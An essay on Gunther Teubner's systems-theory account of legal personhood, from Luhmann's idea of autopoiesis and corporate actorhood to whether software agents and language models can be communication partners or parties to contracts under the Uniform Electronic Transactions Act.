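# Gunther Teubner's systems theory of legal personhood and its extension to software agents

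## How Luhmann and Teubner understand law and persons

Gunther Teubner is a German private lawyer and legal sociologist, best known for his work on how law relates to the rest of society. His theory of legal personhood addresses what makes something a person in law, able to own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Teubner holds that law makes all its persons, including human beings, whereas a common view is that human beings are persons by nature and that companies, associations and states are persons because the law treats them as such. He uses "person" to mean a point inside communication to which others attribute acts. A human being, an organisation or a computer program may stand behind that point. He first worked out the theory for the corporation and later drew on it to argue for a limited legal status for software agents, which are programs that pursue goals and make choices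 their users have not fixed in advance.

The theory builds on the sociology of Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998). Teubner already followed Luhmann while teaching at Bremen, where the law school thought Luhmann reactionary. He made systems theory the foundation of his own work after he moved to the European University Institute in Florence, where he spent thirteen years. In 2023 he explained that he had been dissatisfied with his earlier method, which looked for single points at which sociology could enter legal doctrine. He wanted a theory of society that could support private law as a whole, and only Luhmann's seemed to him capable of that. In adopting it, he gave up the hope that law could steer society directly.

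### Communication and minds

Luhmann holds that society consists only of communications. Many economists and sociologists instead explain social events by what individual people do and intend, a position known as methodological individualism. They would describe a court as a number of people acting under rules. For Luhmann, each communication combines an utterance, a piece of information and an understanding of the two. When a landlord leaves a note that the rent is due on Friday, the note is the utterance and the deadline is the information, but communication takes place only when the tenant reads the note and understands both.

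The tenant may read it with dread. For Luhmann, that dread belongs to a different system, the tenant's mind, where one thought or feeling leads to the next. Nothing of it enters the exchange with the landlord until the tenant answers, and the answer is a further communication, which the landlord will understand in his own way. Because a thought is never itself part of a communication, Luhmann places minds outside society, in what he calls its environment. Society still depends on them, since communication would stop at once if nobody perceived or thought anything.

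Luhmann called such systems autopoietic, a term he took from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They had used it for living things, which produce the components they consist of, as a cell does. Langford (2025), in *Between social science and cognitive science*, traces how the idea spread. Luhmann was especially interested in Maturana's account of the brain, which has hardly any direct contact with the outside world and builds its picture of it from its own activity. He then extended the term beyond living things to any system that produces its own elements out of its own elements. Minds qualify because thoughts give rise to thoughts, and society qualifies because communications give rise to communications. Maturana, as Langford notes, had reservations about treating social systems this way. Biology thus gives the theory a vocabulary and an analogy, but no evidence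 that courts or markets work as Luhmann describes.

Such a system is closed in its operations, meaning that nothing from outside can become one of its elements. As the legal sociologist Hubert Rottleuthner, a critic, put it in *A Purified Sociology of Law*, "There is no communication with the environment, only about the environment". Events outside still disturb the system, which responds with its own operations. When two systems disturb each other regularly over a long time, they form a lasting link that Luhmann calls structural coupling, through which each influences the other without exchanging elements. The landlord's note sets off the dread, and the dread may set off a reply, but neither becomes an element of the other's system.

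In *How the Law Thinks*, Teubner (1989) compared Luhmann with Jürgen Habermas and Michel Foucault, contemporaries who also removed the individual from the centre of their theories. Habermas moved the test of truth from the single mind to agreement among people who argue with one another, but on Teubner's reading he never settled whether that agreement is a matter of minds or of communication. Foucault treated the human subject as a product of discourse, but relied on power to explain how discourses change. Luhmann consistently separates mind from communication. Teubner's account of persons depends on that separation, because if no mind can be part of a communication, whoever "acts" in a lawsuit must be something other than a mind.

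### Legal acts as the elements of law

Luhmann holds that modern society has split into several closed networks of communication, among them law, politics, science and the economy. Law sorts conduct into legal and illegal. Teubner (1993) applied this theory to law in *Law as an Autopoietic System* (first published in German in 1989). He saw two camps in legal theory that failed to engage with each other. Analytical theorists treated law as a self-standing set of rules and risked overlooking society, while sociologists studied the social life around law but had no concepts for its independence. Teubner explained that independence by describing law as a network of communications that keeps reproducing itself. Its elements are legal acts, such as judgments, statutes and contracts. Rules are structures that these acts produce and draw on. Judges, lawyers and clients, as living people, belong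 to the network's environment.

Langford describes the book's three-stage account of how law became autonomous, which Teubner added because he thought Luhmann's version of autopoiesis was too limited. The last stage begins when the legal system describes and produces its own components and these become linked in a circle, which Teubner calls a hypercycle.

Teubner (2001), in *Alienating Justice*, describes legal validity as passing only along chains of judgments, statutes and contracts. For example, a bakery orders ten tonnes of flour from a mill, for delivery by 1 March. The exchange of promises binds both sides only because a statute, and earlier judgments on it, give such exchanges legal force. The mill delivers three weeks late, and the bakery sends a notice ending the contract. The notice has an effect because the contract and the statute provide for it. When the bakery sues, the court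 refers to the contract, the notice, the statute and previous cases on delay. An appeal court then rules on the first court's judgment, and two years later another judge cites the appeal ruling in a dispute about roof tiles. Each act takes its validity from earlier acts and offers a starting point for later ones.

Much of what the two sides care about stays out of the chain. The baker feels let down by an old friend, and the miller's grinding machine broke at the worst moment. Lawyers can use these facts only after turning them into legal questions, such as whether a broken machine excuses the delay or how much of the lost business counts as damage. In Teubner's view, the question the court decides has little or nothing to do with the quarrel the parties began with. The contract is also an economic transaction and an agreement to produce something, as Teubner puts it in *In the Blind Spot*,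 and in those settings it leads to a payment or a delivery instead of a judgment.

Teubner's preference for acts over rules is partly a choice of description, since a lawyer could retell the flour case as the application of rules and leave nothing out. The choice is useful because a rule does not produce the next judgment by itself, and a theory built from events can describe law as it changes. *The King's Many Bodies*, one of his later essays, accordingly drops the idea of a stable system of rules and describes law as a chain of operations.

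Closure is most plausible where law and science disagree. Teubner points out that a factual finding in a final judgment stands even if scientists can show that it is wrong, with a few narrow exceptions. But courts also have to listen to experts, and a lawyer who ignored new scientific evidence would be failing a client. Teubner concedes that closure makes such contact hard to explain, and he calls this the "blind spot" of Luhmann's theory. He proposes that a single event can belong to two networks at once. A contract, for example, is both a legal act and an ordinary social event, and it has its own meaning in each network.

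### How law constructs its persons

*How the Law Thinks* bases its account of persons on the closure of law. Legal communication can continue only if its events count as somebody's acts. For example, a breach needs someone who broke the contract, and a judgment needs a judge and parties. Teubner uses "attribution" to mean treating an event as the act of a particular person, who thereby counts as an actor. Living people, the natural candidates for this role, are outside communication, and no legal act can directly observe their thoughts and motives. Teubner concludes that legal communication produces its own actors. He calls them "role-bundles" and "character-masks", and he counts plaintiffs, defendants, judges, legislators, corporations and the state among them.

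Courts often ask whether someone consented, made a mistake or meant to kill, but Teubner argues that the mental states in a judgment are themselves legal constructs. Contract law supports him fairly well. If someone says "agreed" on the telephone while secretly intending not to be bound, German law disregards the secret reservation and attributes to them an intention to be bound, based on their conduct.

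Criminal law fits this account less well. A criminal court often tries to find out what the defendant had in mind, and a wrong finding is a mistake even if nobody ever discovers it. Teubner writes that human individuals reappear in communication as constructs with "no correspondence to consciousness", but his premises do not support so strong a claim. A doctor cannot feel a patient's pain but can still describe it more or less accurately. Similarly, a court has no direct access to a mind and must work with a description, but that description may still correspond to what the person thought. Teubner himself denies that law invents reality at will, since it builds its models under constant disturbance from people's intentions and strategies. His theory of persons needs only the weaker claim that the person in a court file is a legal description distinct from the living human being.

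Teubner illustrates this with a sentence from *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), a case about whether New Hampshire could rewrite a college's charter. Chief Justice John Marshall of the United States Supreme Court called the corporation an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, existing only in contemplation of law". Teubner extends this description to every legal person, including individual human beings. This undermines the usual view that the human being is the real person and the company a copy, though Teubner still has to explain separately how an organisation becomes an actor at all. Even if all legal persons are constructs, the law may have better reasons for constructing some than others.

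A construct, in Teubner's sense, has practical effects. *Alienating Justice* retells a story about a sheikh who leaves half of his camels to one son, a quarter to another and a sixth to the youngest. He dies with eleven camels, and the sons quarrel. A judge lends them a twelfth. The sons then take six, three and two, which makes eleven, and the judge gets his camel back. Teubner sees the borrowed camel as a legal fiction that makes an insoluble conflict decidable.

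Legal persons have a similar function. In a 2000 article that Langford discusses, Teubner and the economist Michael Hutter call them real fictions. They write that a social system refers to the minds around it through persons, and lets those minds disturb it, but has no direct access to them. The baker who sues wants money, but the baker's anger gives the courts a conflict to decide, and they develop a new norm about late delivery from that conflict. Hutter and Teubner call this relation parasitic because people who pursue their own rights unintentionally serve as functionaries of the legal system.

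Luhmann looked at the same link from the side of the mind in his essay "Die Form 'Person'" ("The Form 'Person'", 1991). On Langford's account, Luhmann separates the person from the mind, which works by distinguishing between itself and everything else. A person is a set of social expectations about how someone will behave, and these limit what that individual can do without surprising others. The miller knows that people expect him to keep his delivery dates, and this knowledge shapes what he thinks and does, although no communication has entered his mind. The person is thus a form of structural coupling through which a social system's expectations influence a mind that the system cannot enter. This adds to the picture of a mask that law puts on people from outside, because people learn to live with the mask and partly guide their conduct by it.

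### The charge of dehumanisation

Early critics objected that this theory left no room for people. Christophe Grzegorczyk wrote in 1989 of a "dehumanisation totale du droit" (a total dehumanisation of law). Others complained that Luhmann and his followers had no place for actors and their intentions, or for the individual as a knower. Teubner called the charge "plainly wrong" and answered that human beings have a "double identity". In their social existence they are "pale constructs" of law and other systems, while in their mental existence they are themselves "vibrant autopoietic systems". The theory keeps the human mind as a centre of cognition and adds others, including law.

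Systems theory includes people as minds in the environment of society, and communication depends on them at every moment. This adequately answers the complaint that the theory forgets about people. An individualist will still deny that anything other than a person can know or think, but that dispute is about how to explain society and doesn't affect anyone's dignity.

The moral objection is that law ought to treat people as people. An asylum seeker might tell a tribunal what happened to her and find that it considers only whether her case fits a category. Knowing that her mind remains a vibrant system elsewhere would give her little comfort. The double identity describes her place in the theory, but it does not explain why her suffering, which lies outside communication, should count in the tribunal's decision, or what the tribunal owes her. Teubner's 1989 reply therefore answers the descriptive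 objection but not the moral one.

A defender could say that a descriptive theory need not answer a moral demand, and that one needs the distinction between the living woman and her legal mask even to say what went wrong at the hearing. Both points are fair, and Teubner later used the distinction himself. In 1965, Luhmann had explained fundamental rights chiefly by their function, which was to stop politics from taking over the rest of society. In a 2011 text quoted by Langford, Teubner connected such rights with dangers to the individual's "integrity of body and mind" that come from anonymous processes of communication. Rights should now protect the living human being. Systems theory can describe how communication wears people down, but Teubner has to look outside the theory for the moral premise that this is wrong and that law should prevent it.

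## Why Teubner holds that a corporation is a real actor

If law constructs all its persons, a company is no more artificial in law than its shareholders are. That does not explain why people treat companies as actors. When a company closes a plant, newspapers report that the company did it, and the workers are angry with the company as well as with its managers. Lawyers have argued since the nineteenth century about what, if anything, this way of talking refers to. Fleischer (2023), in *Große Debatten im Gesellschaftsrecht*, traces the debate across several countries and finds that it had faded before an unexpected recent revival.

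### Fiction, living group or bundle of contracts

The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny gave the fiction theory its classic form. He argued that only human beings have a will, so only they can hold rights in the full sense. On this view, a company that owns land is an owner only by a legal fiction, adopted for practical reasons, and real people act for it as a guardian acts for a small child. The theory works well for companies that are little more than paperwork. Someone can register a company in the morning and have it own a ship by the evening, although it has no staff or office.

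Gustav Radbruch, an early twentieth-century German legal philosopher, extended the idea to everybody. *The Legal Person and Its Other* quotes him calling physical and legal persons alike "creations of the legal order". Teubner agrees with him on this. But Radbruch still thought it worth asking whether anything stood behind a company before the law recognised it, and under the fiction theory, the only answer is the individual people involved.

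Otto von Gierke, the historian of German associations, held that a living group stands behind the corporation. In his view, a guild, a cooperative or a town has a will of its own, which its members form together and its organs carry out, and the law recognises groups that already exist. Gierke could point out that many groups were active long before they had a legal form. German law also makes an association liable when its board harms someone in the course of its duties, which makes more sense if the board's act is the association's own. The weak point of his theory is the group will, since nobody has found one apart from the members' wills and the ways they combine them.

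Economists took the opposite view. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the firm as a set of contracts with one central party, who monitors the work of the others. On this view "the company" is shorthand for a long list of agreements among shareholders, lenders, managers and employees. The theory is strongest when applied to proposals to make companies pay for something. A tax on companies, for example, comes out of dividends, wages or prices, so people always end up paying it. By the time of Teubner's lecture *Rights of Non-humans?* (2007), legal economists had persuaded many lawyers that the legal person was at best a fiction and perhaps a superfluous myth.

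In *How the Law Thinks*, Teubner argues against Max Weber's more careful version of individualism. Weber held that only individuals act, because only they attach a meaning to what they do, but he didn't dismiss collective concepts as mistakes. People think of the state or the company partly as something that exists and partly as something with authority over them, and these ideas have "a powerful, often a decisive, causal influence" on their conduct. When a clerk refuses a loan because "the bank doesn't allow it", Weber can explain the refusal by what the clerk believes about the bank and expects from colleagues who believe the same, so a rival theory must account for something this explanation leaves out.

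### How decisions become a company's acts

Teubner set out his alternative in *Enterprise Corporatism* (1988; working paper 1987). Luhmann had already defined a collective actor as an organised social system that describes itself as a unit and has acts attributed to that unit. Teubner connected this concept with the legal person. He agrees with Gierke that a company already exists when the law recognises it, but he denies that it is a group of people.

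In Teubner's account, an organisation consists of decisions. Each decision refers to earlier ones and prepares later ones, much as legal acts do in law, and the members as living people belong to the organisation's environment. Teubner also writes that organisations "think", meaning that their internal communication builds up a picture of the world that may differ from any member's. For example, six departments of a company may each supply figures for a sales forecast, and the total can guide the company for a year even if none of the people who supplied the figures believes it.

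An organisation becomes an actor only when its communications describe it as a unit and people treat certain events as that unit's acts. Teubner calls the result a "cyclical linkage of identity and action". An event counts as the organisation's act because the organisation already has an identity, and that identity comes from the earlier acts attributed to it.

Suppose a company that sells garden furniture has three directors, and a bankrupt supplier's factory comes up for sale. The directors' private wishes cannot commit the company to buying it. Their votes can, but only because the articles of association, which the founders signed years ago, set up a board and its voting rules, and a later shareholders' meeting elected these three people to it. They vote, and the secretary records in the minutes that the company will offer two million euros. The three votes now count as a single decision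 made by the company. The seller's lawyer replies to the company, and a bank lends it the money after reading its accounts, which record the results of ten years of decisions. When the sale is complete, the company owns the factory and owes the debt, and the directors' personal property and debts are unchanged.

The purchase then changes the company identity that led to it. The annual report now describes the company as a manufacturer instead of a retailer, and that description affects what the board decides next. A manufacturer needs a safety officer and has to settle wages with factory workers. A proposal to import cheap chairs, routine a year earlier, now looks like a threat to the company's own plant. In ten years, three other people may sit on the board, but they will still have to deal with the factory "we" bought.

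Because of this cycle, Teubner does not need to assume a group will. He insists that his theory is not a return to collectivism, because he replaces the individual with processes of communication rather than with a larger being above individuals. In the 2007 lecture he writes that a collective actor is "not a group of people but a series of messages".

Teubner is less clear about who gives the actor its identity. His 1988 account centres on self-description, which suggests that an organisation makes itself an actor. In 2007 he puts more emphasis on the organisation's surroundings. Markets construct firms as collectives, and without this, he writes, firms would be "nothing but bundles of individual contracts". International politics similarly pushes peoples and territories into the form of a state, because it admits only those that can communicate as a unit. His full definition joins the two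 ideas by requiring a self-description that is "socially binding", so a company's account of itself counts only if others accept it. The later version still concedes a lot to the economists, because it implies that they would be right about any firm whose trading partners dealt only with the individuals in it.

### Actors without legal personality

Legal recognition gives a social actor of this kind considerable advantages. The furniture company can own the factory in its own name and go to court over it. Its debts do not normally fall on the shareholders, and it can outlive all of them, which lawyers call legal immortality. Outsiders can bring claims against the company itself, so the seller need not find out who sat on the board when the contract was made. Teubner considers the invention of the legal person the law's great contribution to the rise of modern organisations. But organisations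 can act in society before the law recognises them, or even if it never does.

Early German labour unions, for example, lacked legal personality because they stayed unregistered. The Civil Code of 1900 allowed the authorities to object when an association with political or social aims applied for registration. The unions nevertheless called strikes, collected dues and negotiated wages, and employers knew that they were dealing with the metalworkers' union rather than with several thousand separate metalworkers. An opponent could sue such a union, but the union could not sue in its own name in the ordinary civil courts until the Federal Court of Justice began to allow it in the 1960s. The contract theory has trouble explaining the employers' conduct, which makes sense only if they expected the union to keep its word after its officials had changed. The fiction theory has trouble too, because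 the law had not yet made the union a legal person.

A social movement is a harder case. Its supporters say "we", and the press reports that the movement has rejected a government offer, so both of Teubner's conditions seem to hold. But a movement may have no procedure for deciding who can reject an offer on its behalf. If two spokespeople contradict each other, nobody can say what the movement has decided. Gehring and Marx call the emergence of collective agency in groups without a hierarchy "a puzzling phenomenon". Teubner's theory does not resolve the puzzle, but it suggests that movements are actors to a degree, and become more fully so as they develop ways of making decisions.

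The ship-owning company registered that morning shows the opposite mismatch, because it is a legal person with almost no decisions behind it. The fiction theory describes it better than Teubner does. His account of what lies behind the legal person fits working organisations, which matter most in practice, but the law gives the same status to many companies that hardly organise anything.

### The enterprise interest and corporate groups

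Teubner's theory of the company also had a political purpose. "Corporatism" usually means that governments, employers and unions settle economic policy by negotiation, and the title *Enterprise Corporatism* applies the idea to the single enterprise. Its subtitle links the "essence" of the legal person with a new industrial policy. If the enterprise is an actor distinct from everyone involved in it, its interest can differ from that of its shareholders. In the 1980s Teubner tried to give German company law a pluralistic concept of the "enterprise interest" on this basis. He wanted a constitution for the company that would protect its autonomy against one-sided control by the capital markets.

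The theory supports only part of this programme. It shows that "the interest of the company" can mean something other than "the interest of the shareholders". But a company could just as well describe itself as a device for earning dividends and act accordingly, so Teubner needs a further argument about what companies are for to show that directors ought to give weight to employees or the public. In 2023 he recalled that German company lawyers had met his proposals with icy silence, while American colleagues answered, in the spirit of Milton Friedman, that the only social responsibility of business was to make a profit.

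Teubner's work on corporate groups met more open resistance. A group consists of a parent company and its subsidiaries, each a separate legal person, and a subsidiary's creditors normally have no claim on the parent. If a chemicals subsidiary with few assets poisons a river, its victims may get little, even if the parent set the safety budget. Teubner argued that in such cases the legal boundaries between companies may not match the boundaries of the actor. He described groups as "many-headed hydras", networks in which both the member companies and the network itself act. *The many-headed hydra* (1993) treats networks as higher-order collective actors. He proposed drastically expanding group liability to match.

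By about 1990, opinion among German lawyers had turned against "piercing the veil", in which a court disregards a company's separate personality and lets creditors reach whoever stands behind it. They had come to favour special liability rules for corporate groups, which seemed more precise and closer to the statutes. In *Die ,Politik des Gesetzes' im Recht der Konzernhaftung*, Teubner summed up the mood as piercing being "out" and group liability "in", but he argued for piercing in a "sectoral" form. The kindest comment he remembers on his hydra article was "free-floating construction", which he took to mean "unlawful".

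The critics had a reasonable point. Parliaments allow companies to limit their liability so that people can invest without risking everything they own, and showing that a corporate group acts as a unit does not settle whether that policy should give way. A liability test based on collective actorhood could also be evaded. *Organization without actorhood* (2018) examines highly complex relations between organisations that do not together form an actor, and finds that this arrangement lets those involved avoid responsibility. Under such a test, a group's lawyers would advise it never to describe itself as a single actor. A rule based on who controlled the safety budget would be harder to evade, and it would not need Teubner's theory.

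### Whether people still make every decision

A company can make a decision that most of its directors oppose, which complicates the individualist view that "the company" is only a convenient name for the people in it. Suppose a company's articles require its board to vote separately on whether the price of a factory is fair and whether the company can afford the loan, and to buy the factory if both votes pass. Anna votes yes on both. Ben thinks the price is fair but the loan is too large. Clara thinks the company can afford the loan but the price is too high. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the company buys the factory, although Ben and Clara both believe it should not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the articles had required a single vote on the purchase, the same three directors with the same opinions would have rejected it.

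The company's decision is therefore not the sum of what its directors think it should do. Weber's followers can readily accept this, because they can explain the purchase by the three votes, the voting rule that other people wrote, and everyone's willingness to follow it, without mentioning an actor over and above the people. *Corporate Actors* (Flam, 1990) similarly describes how such actors arise. Members hand decision-making rights and control upwards, and the resulting body then acts independently of its creators' intentions and interests. An individualist can treat that independence as another unintended consequence, like a traffic jam that no driver wanted.

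Teubner's better reply is that anyone who explains the company by what its people did has already mentioned the company in describing their actions. Clara's raised hand, for example, is a vote only because earlier decisions made her a director and made this gathering a board meeting. Weber would answer that the company appears in that description only as an idea in people's heads. But suppose the articles require all three directors to be present and only two turn up, each sincerely believing that two are enough. A court may later hold their decision void despite what everyone believed at the time, because it looks to the earlier decisions on record.

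The individualist can still reply that judges are people and that people wrote the record. The two sides cannot settle this because they want different things from an explanation. Teubner has good grounds for saying that a company's acts do not reduce to its members' intentions, and that we often cannot describe what the members do without referring to the company. He has not shown that communications, rather than people, produce the next decision. That conclusion depends on accepting Luhmann's premise that society consists only of communications.

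Teubner also assumes that attribution is enough to make an actor. A medieval village that thanked its patron saint for the harvest attributed an act to the saint, but few sociologists would conclude that this made the saint a real actor. The 1988 version of his theory can exclude the saint because the saint's name does not refer to an organised series of decisions. The 2007 version has more trouble excluding the saint because it lets the surrounding system construct the actor.

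The assumption is harmless in much of company law, since a creditor needs only a debtor with an address and some assets. It is not harmless in punishment, because a fine for bribery ultimately falls on shareholders and employees who may have known nothing about the bribe. Attributing the bribe to the company lets a court decide whom to fine, but it does not explain why those people should bear the fine.

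## Luhmann, Latour and Teubner on which non-humans can act

If society creates actors by attributing acts to them, it can also create actors that are neither people nor organisations. Teubner explored this possibility in "Rights of Non-humans?", a 2006 journal article that he also gave as a lecture in 2007. The article opens with a case from 1522, in which a church court at Autun in Burgundy tried the local rats for destroying the barley crop. The rats' lawyer, Barthélemy Chassenée, raised so many procedural points that the judges could not settle on a date for the rats to appear and adjourned the case indefinitely. Western European courts held more than two hundred well-recorded trials of animals between the ninth and nineteenth centuries.

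Modern science and individualism ended the trials of such defendants and left the human individual as the only plausible actor. Teubner thinks the campaign for the rights of animals and nature and the arrival of software that makes contracts have reopened the question of what else can act. His answer lies between those of two sociologists. Luhmann accepts only people and social systems as actors, while Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, accepts far more.

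### Personification as a way of handling uncertainty

Economists say that treating a group as a person saves the cost of many separate contracts, and sociologists say that it helps people pool resources. Teubner adds that personification helps people act when they can't see how something works. Suppose a florist buys roses from a wholesaler that sells through a software agent. The agent sets prices from stock levels, the weather and her past orders, and she doesn't know how it combines them. If she treats it as a seller, she no longer has to work out the causes of a price. Instead, she has to guess how it will respond to an offer, and she can find out by making one.

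Teubner says that personification usually involves three presumptions, which he also calls fictions. The first is the black box, in which the florist stops trying to explain the program's inner workings and watches only how its output changes with what she does. For example, she offers 60 cents a stem for 400 white roses, and the program returns a quote of 85 cents.

The second is double contingency, a term Luhmann took from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. It describes a meeting of two parties who could each act differently and whose choices depend on what they expect of each other. The florist now treats the 85 cents as a choice that the seller might change. She doesn't mention that the roses are for a wedding on Saturday because she expects a higher price if she does, a precaution she wouldn't take with a set of scales.

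The third presumption is addressability. The florist asks whether the price would fall if she bought six hundred stems. The program replies that white roses are scarce until Thursday but cream ones cost 70 cents. She takes this as an answer to her question, as if the program had understood her, had reasons of its own and might be bluffing.

Teubner notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar result with the "intentional stance", in which people predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as rational. In Teubner's version, treating the program as a person only has to let the florist decide what to do next. She doesn't have to predict anything, and the program doesn't have to be rational. He also concedes that personification is one strategy among several. She could instead record a year of quotes and fit a formula to them.

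This explains why personification is useful, but it doesn't show which things are actors, because the florist benefits whether or not her three presumptions are true. The strategy also requires something that responds when addressed. The program does, since its quotes change with the florist's offers, but the rats of Autun never reacted to a summons.

### Luhmann's limit and Latour's lower threshold

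Luhmann held that only people and social systems can act because he thought artificial intelligence manipulates symbols but does not form meaning. In his theory, forming meaning is selecting one possibility while others remain in view. A florist who settles on cream roses could still have chosen pink ones or cancelled the order, and those alternatives give her choice its meaning. A conventional program, on this account, only carries out its next step. Organisations do form meaning because they consist of communications, which select in this way.

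Teubner also reads Luhmann as arguing from history that the successful actions of companies and states justify treating them as persons and discredit doing the same with rats or computers. That is a weak reason, since the success of companies is no evidence about machines that nobody had yet tried in the role. Luhmann was also less certain about excluding computers than this argument suggests. As Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher point out in *From intelligence to autopoiesis* (2025), he doubted whether comparing computers with human consciousness was the right problem, and he asked what would follow if machines formed their own structural coupling with minds and society.

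Latour requires much less. His "actant" needs only what he calls recalcitrance, meaning that it resists what current science would lead people to expect. It doesn't need a mind or speech. A cattle disease that spreads along routes no theory predicts would qualify. Scientists can't give farmers a plain yes or no about it, and ministries and consumers have to change their plans because of it. Latour requires only that actants "modify other actors through a series of trials" that someone can list.

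This lower threshold is useful to Teubner because only people and organisations meet the usual one. He argues that before a social system treats something as a full person, it must assume that there is understanding behind the mask, assume that the person expects understanding from others, and be open to disturbance by what the person contributes. For an actant, he requires only double contingency.

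Teubner then narrows Latour's category, suggesting that interaction succeeds only with actants that can deal with "proto-meaning", such as adaptable software agents and domesticated animals. He doesn't define proto-meaning. A dog and a pricing program have little in common internally, but both change their behaviour according to how people treat them, which a river does not do in the same way. That responsiveness would be a reasonable criterion, but it poorly fits one of Teubner's own examples, playing chess with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue responded to every move, but its engineers did most of the adapting between games.

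An actant cannot negotiate a treaty or defend a lawsuit. For such tasks, Teubner adopts a second concept from Latour, the hybrid, which is an association of humans and non-humans that pools their abilities. The humans supply the communication, and the non-humans their own unpredictable behaviour. To answer the objection that hybrids are just human actors under another name, Teubner compares the human members to a company's managers, who act for the company and not for themselves.

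The comparison with companies only partly works. Suppose the florist gives a buying program a budget, and it fills her shop with yellow tulips because other shops have overlooked them. She would not have chosen the tulips, and the program could not have paid for them, so the purchase reflects both. But a company also has an identity that others recognise, based on its self-description and a record of decisions. Here, the growers and the bank think they dealt with the flower shop. Teubner writes that a hybrid develops its own preferences and even a "self-perception as a living entity". The joint purchase gives some support to the claim about preferences but none to the claim about self-perception.

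### Whether a program's output is communication

The hardest step in the essay is showing that the members of a hybrid communicate with each other. Teubner sees no problem with the florist's messages to the program, but it is unclear how the program's replies could be utterances in Luhmann's sense. He therefore looks at how people take the reply. If the florist distinguishes what the program tells her (white roses are scarce) from the act of telling her (perhaps to sell off the cream ones), and then responds, the reply counts as communication. She relies on a fiction about the program's abilities, but in his view this does not matter as long as the exchange continues. He compares the exchange to prayer, which Luhmann treated as a borderline case of communication, whatever God's "reality status". Teubner concludes that a genuine, though asymmetric, social system emerges between human and machine.

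Luhmann's definition partly supports Teubner, because it makes communication depend on the receiver's understanding. But receivers have understood all sorts of things as messages. Roman priests read the flight of birds as statements from the gods, and the Senate debated and acted on what they reported. Roth and Lien (2026), in *When programmes disagree about programmes*, consider a person who sets two stones side by side, performs a ritual and attributes utterances to each in turn. If the receiver's understanding were the only test, the stones would count as communicating with each other.

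Prayer doesn't help to exclude them, since a sociologist can explain a prayer entirely by what the believer says and understands. The florist's case is different because the reply about cream roses told her something she did not know and depended on what she had asked. Software is therefore a better example than prayer, but only if the test considers what the program does as well as how people read it.

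Elena Esposito, a sociologist who works with Luhmann's theory, has developed this side of the argument. Esposito argues in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that because communication never carries thoughts from one mind to another, an algorithm that doesn't think can be a communication partner if its output lets users produce information that matters to them. Esposito's *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026) contrasts search engines with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A search engine leads users to texts that people wrote, so they communicate through it rather than with it. A language model often composes a reply that nobody had formulated before, and Esposito concludes that the system itself is now the partner.

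The conclusion does not quite follow. If a press officer writes a new sentence in a company's statement, the sentence is still the company's. Similarly, the florist could regard the wholesaler as her partner and the program as the wholesaler's way of speaking. New wording shows that no other human wrote the reply, but people still have to decide whose utterance it is, and they may decide differently in a flower market than in a late-night conversation with a chatbot.

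Zönnchen and colleagues keep Luhmann's limit but still accept that people communicate with language models. In their view, a model computes but does not form meaning, because it cannot apply the distinction between itself and its environment to its own operations. If it writes "Is this step correct?", it is producing a likely continuation, not questioning itself. Users still get replies they cannot predict, and these reflect the choices of the many people whose texts went into the training data. Zönnchen and colleagues call this "virtual double contingency". They doubt that models will ever acquire the missing ability but do not rule it out.

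Experiments on introspection cast some doubt on the claim about self-reference. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes work by the AI researcher Jack Lindsey, who inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and measured how this affected the models' descriptions of their own states. Lindsey found a limited and very unreliable form of introspective awareness. This falls well short of what Luhmann meant by forming meaning, but it suggests that a model's statements about itself do not always come from the surrounding text alone.

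Fenoglio thinks such findings don't remove the main asymmetry. Model outputs circulate as communication, but only humans judge them correct or incorrect and answer for the consequences. Greater capability would not change this, because accountability depends on holding a position in which others can challenge and sanction you. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a program that position. Teubner can accept most of this, since in his theory a legal person is such a position, created by law. But the argument does count against concluding that a program can be responsible just because people understand its output.

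All these accounts involve a human reader. But the florist's buying program might deal directly with the wholesaler's selling program, with nobody reading the messages. Teubner thought we could interpret such dealings as "communication between actants", but he then has to explain who understands the messages. Roth and Lien explored a similar case by passing replies between ChatGPT and Gemini about a short poem written as computer code, in which the program throws an error named "love" and crashes. Gemini's replies settled into a humanist reading and ChatGPT's into a formalist one. Roth and Lien present this as an illustration, not a test, because they chose which replies to pass on and brought in the theory themselves.

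They suggest, without settling the question, that programs may be communicating when later outputs refer selectively to earlier ones, expectations become stable, and further selections build on the results. Two bargaining programs could meet much of this description, though calling their settings "expectations" assumes part of what is in dispute. On Luhmann's terms, the safe claim is that communication takes place once the result reaches a person or organisation, for instance when the florist finds the order in her accounts and queries it.

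### Contracts that no human decided on

Teubner's main evidence that law already deals with machines as actors comes from contracts. German doctrine traditionally required two parties who intended to be bound, which made it hard to explain a tram passenger's dealings with a ticket machine. In 1941 the jurist Günter Haupt proposed the "de facto contract", which someone enters merely by using a standardised service. A critic, Heinrich Lehmann, called the idea a "nuclear bomb of legal thought".

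By 2007 most German lawyers preferred to rely on the law of unjust enrichment, under which a passenger who has gained a ride must pay its price even if there is no valid contract. Others argued that the principle of good faith prevents people who take the ride from denying that they wanted a contract. A third approach attributes the machine's part to its owner. Teubner thinks all these solutions abandon the requirement of intention while appearing to leave contract law intact.

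The tram case doesn't give Teubner's argument enough support. The de facto contract relaxes the requirements for the passenger's intent, and the passenger owes the fare to the tram company, so no lawyer had to decide whether the ticket machine was an actor.

American law is closer to his point. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14 of the Act, "electronic agents of the parties" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The florist's program and the wholesaler's program can therefore conclude a sale while both owners are asleep. The Act attributes the contract to the florist and the wholesaler, who are bound by it, and does not make either program a party, as Teubner acknowledges. The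 rule is meant to stop people from escaping a contract by saying that nobody intended it.

The same section covers a person who deals with a program. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *Automated transaction*, includes an individual who takes steps that he or she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal. It refers to the individual's freedom and knowledge but doesn't mention any freedom or knowledge of the program's.

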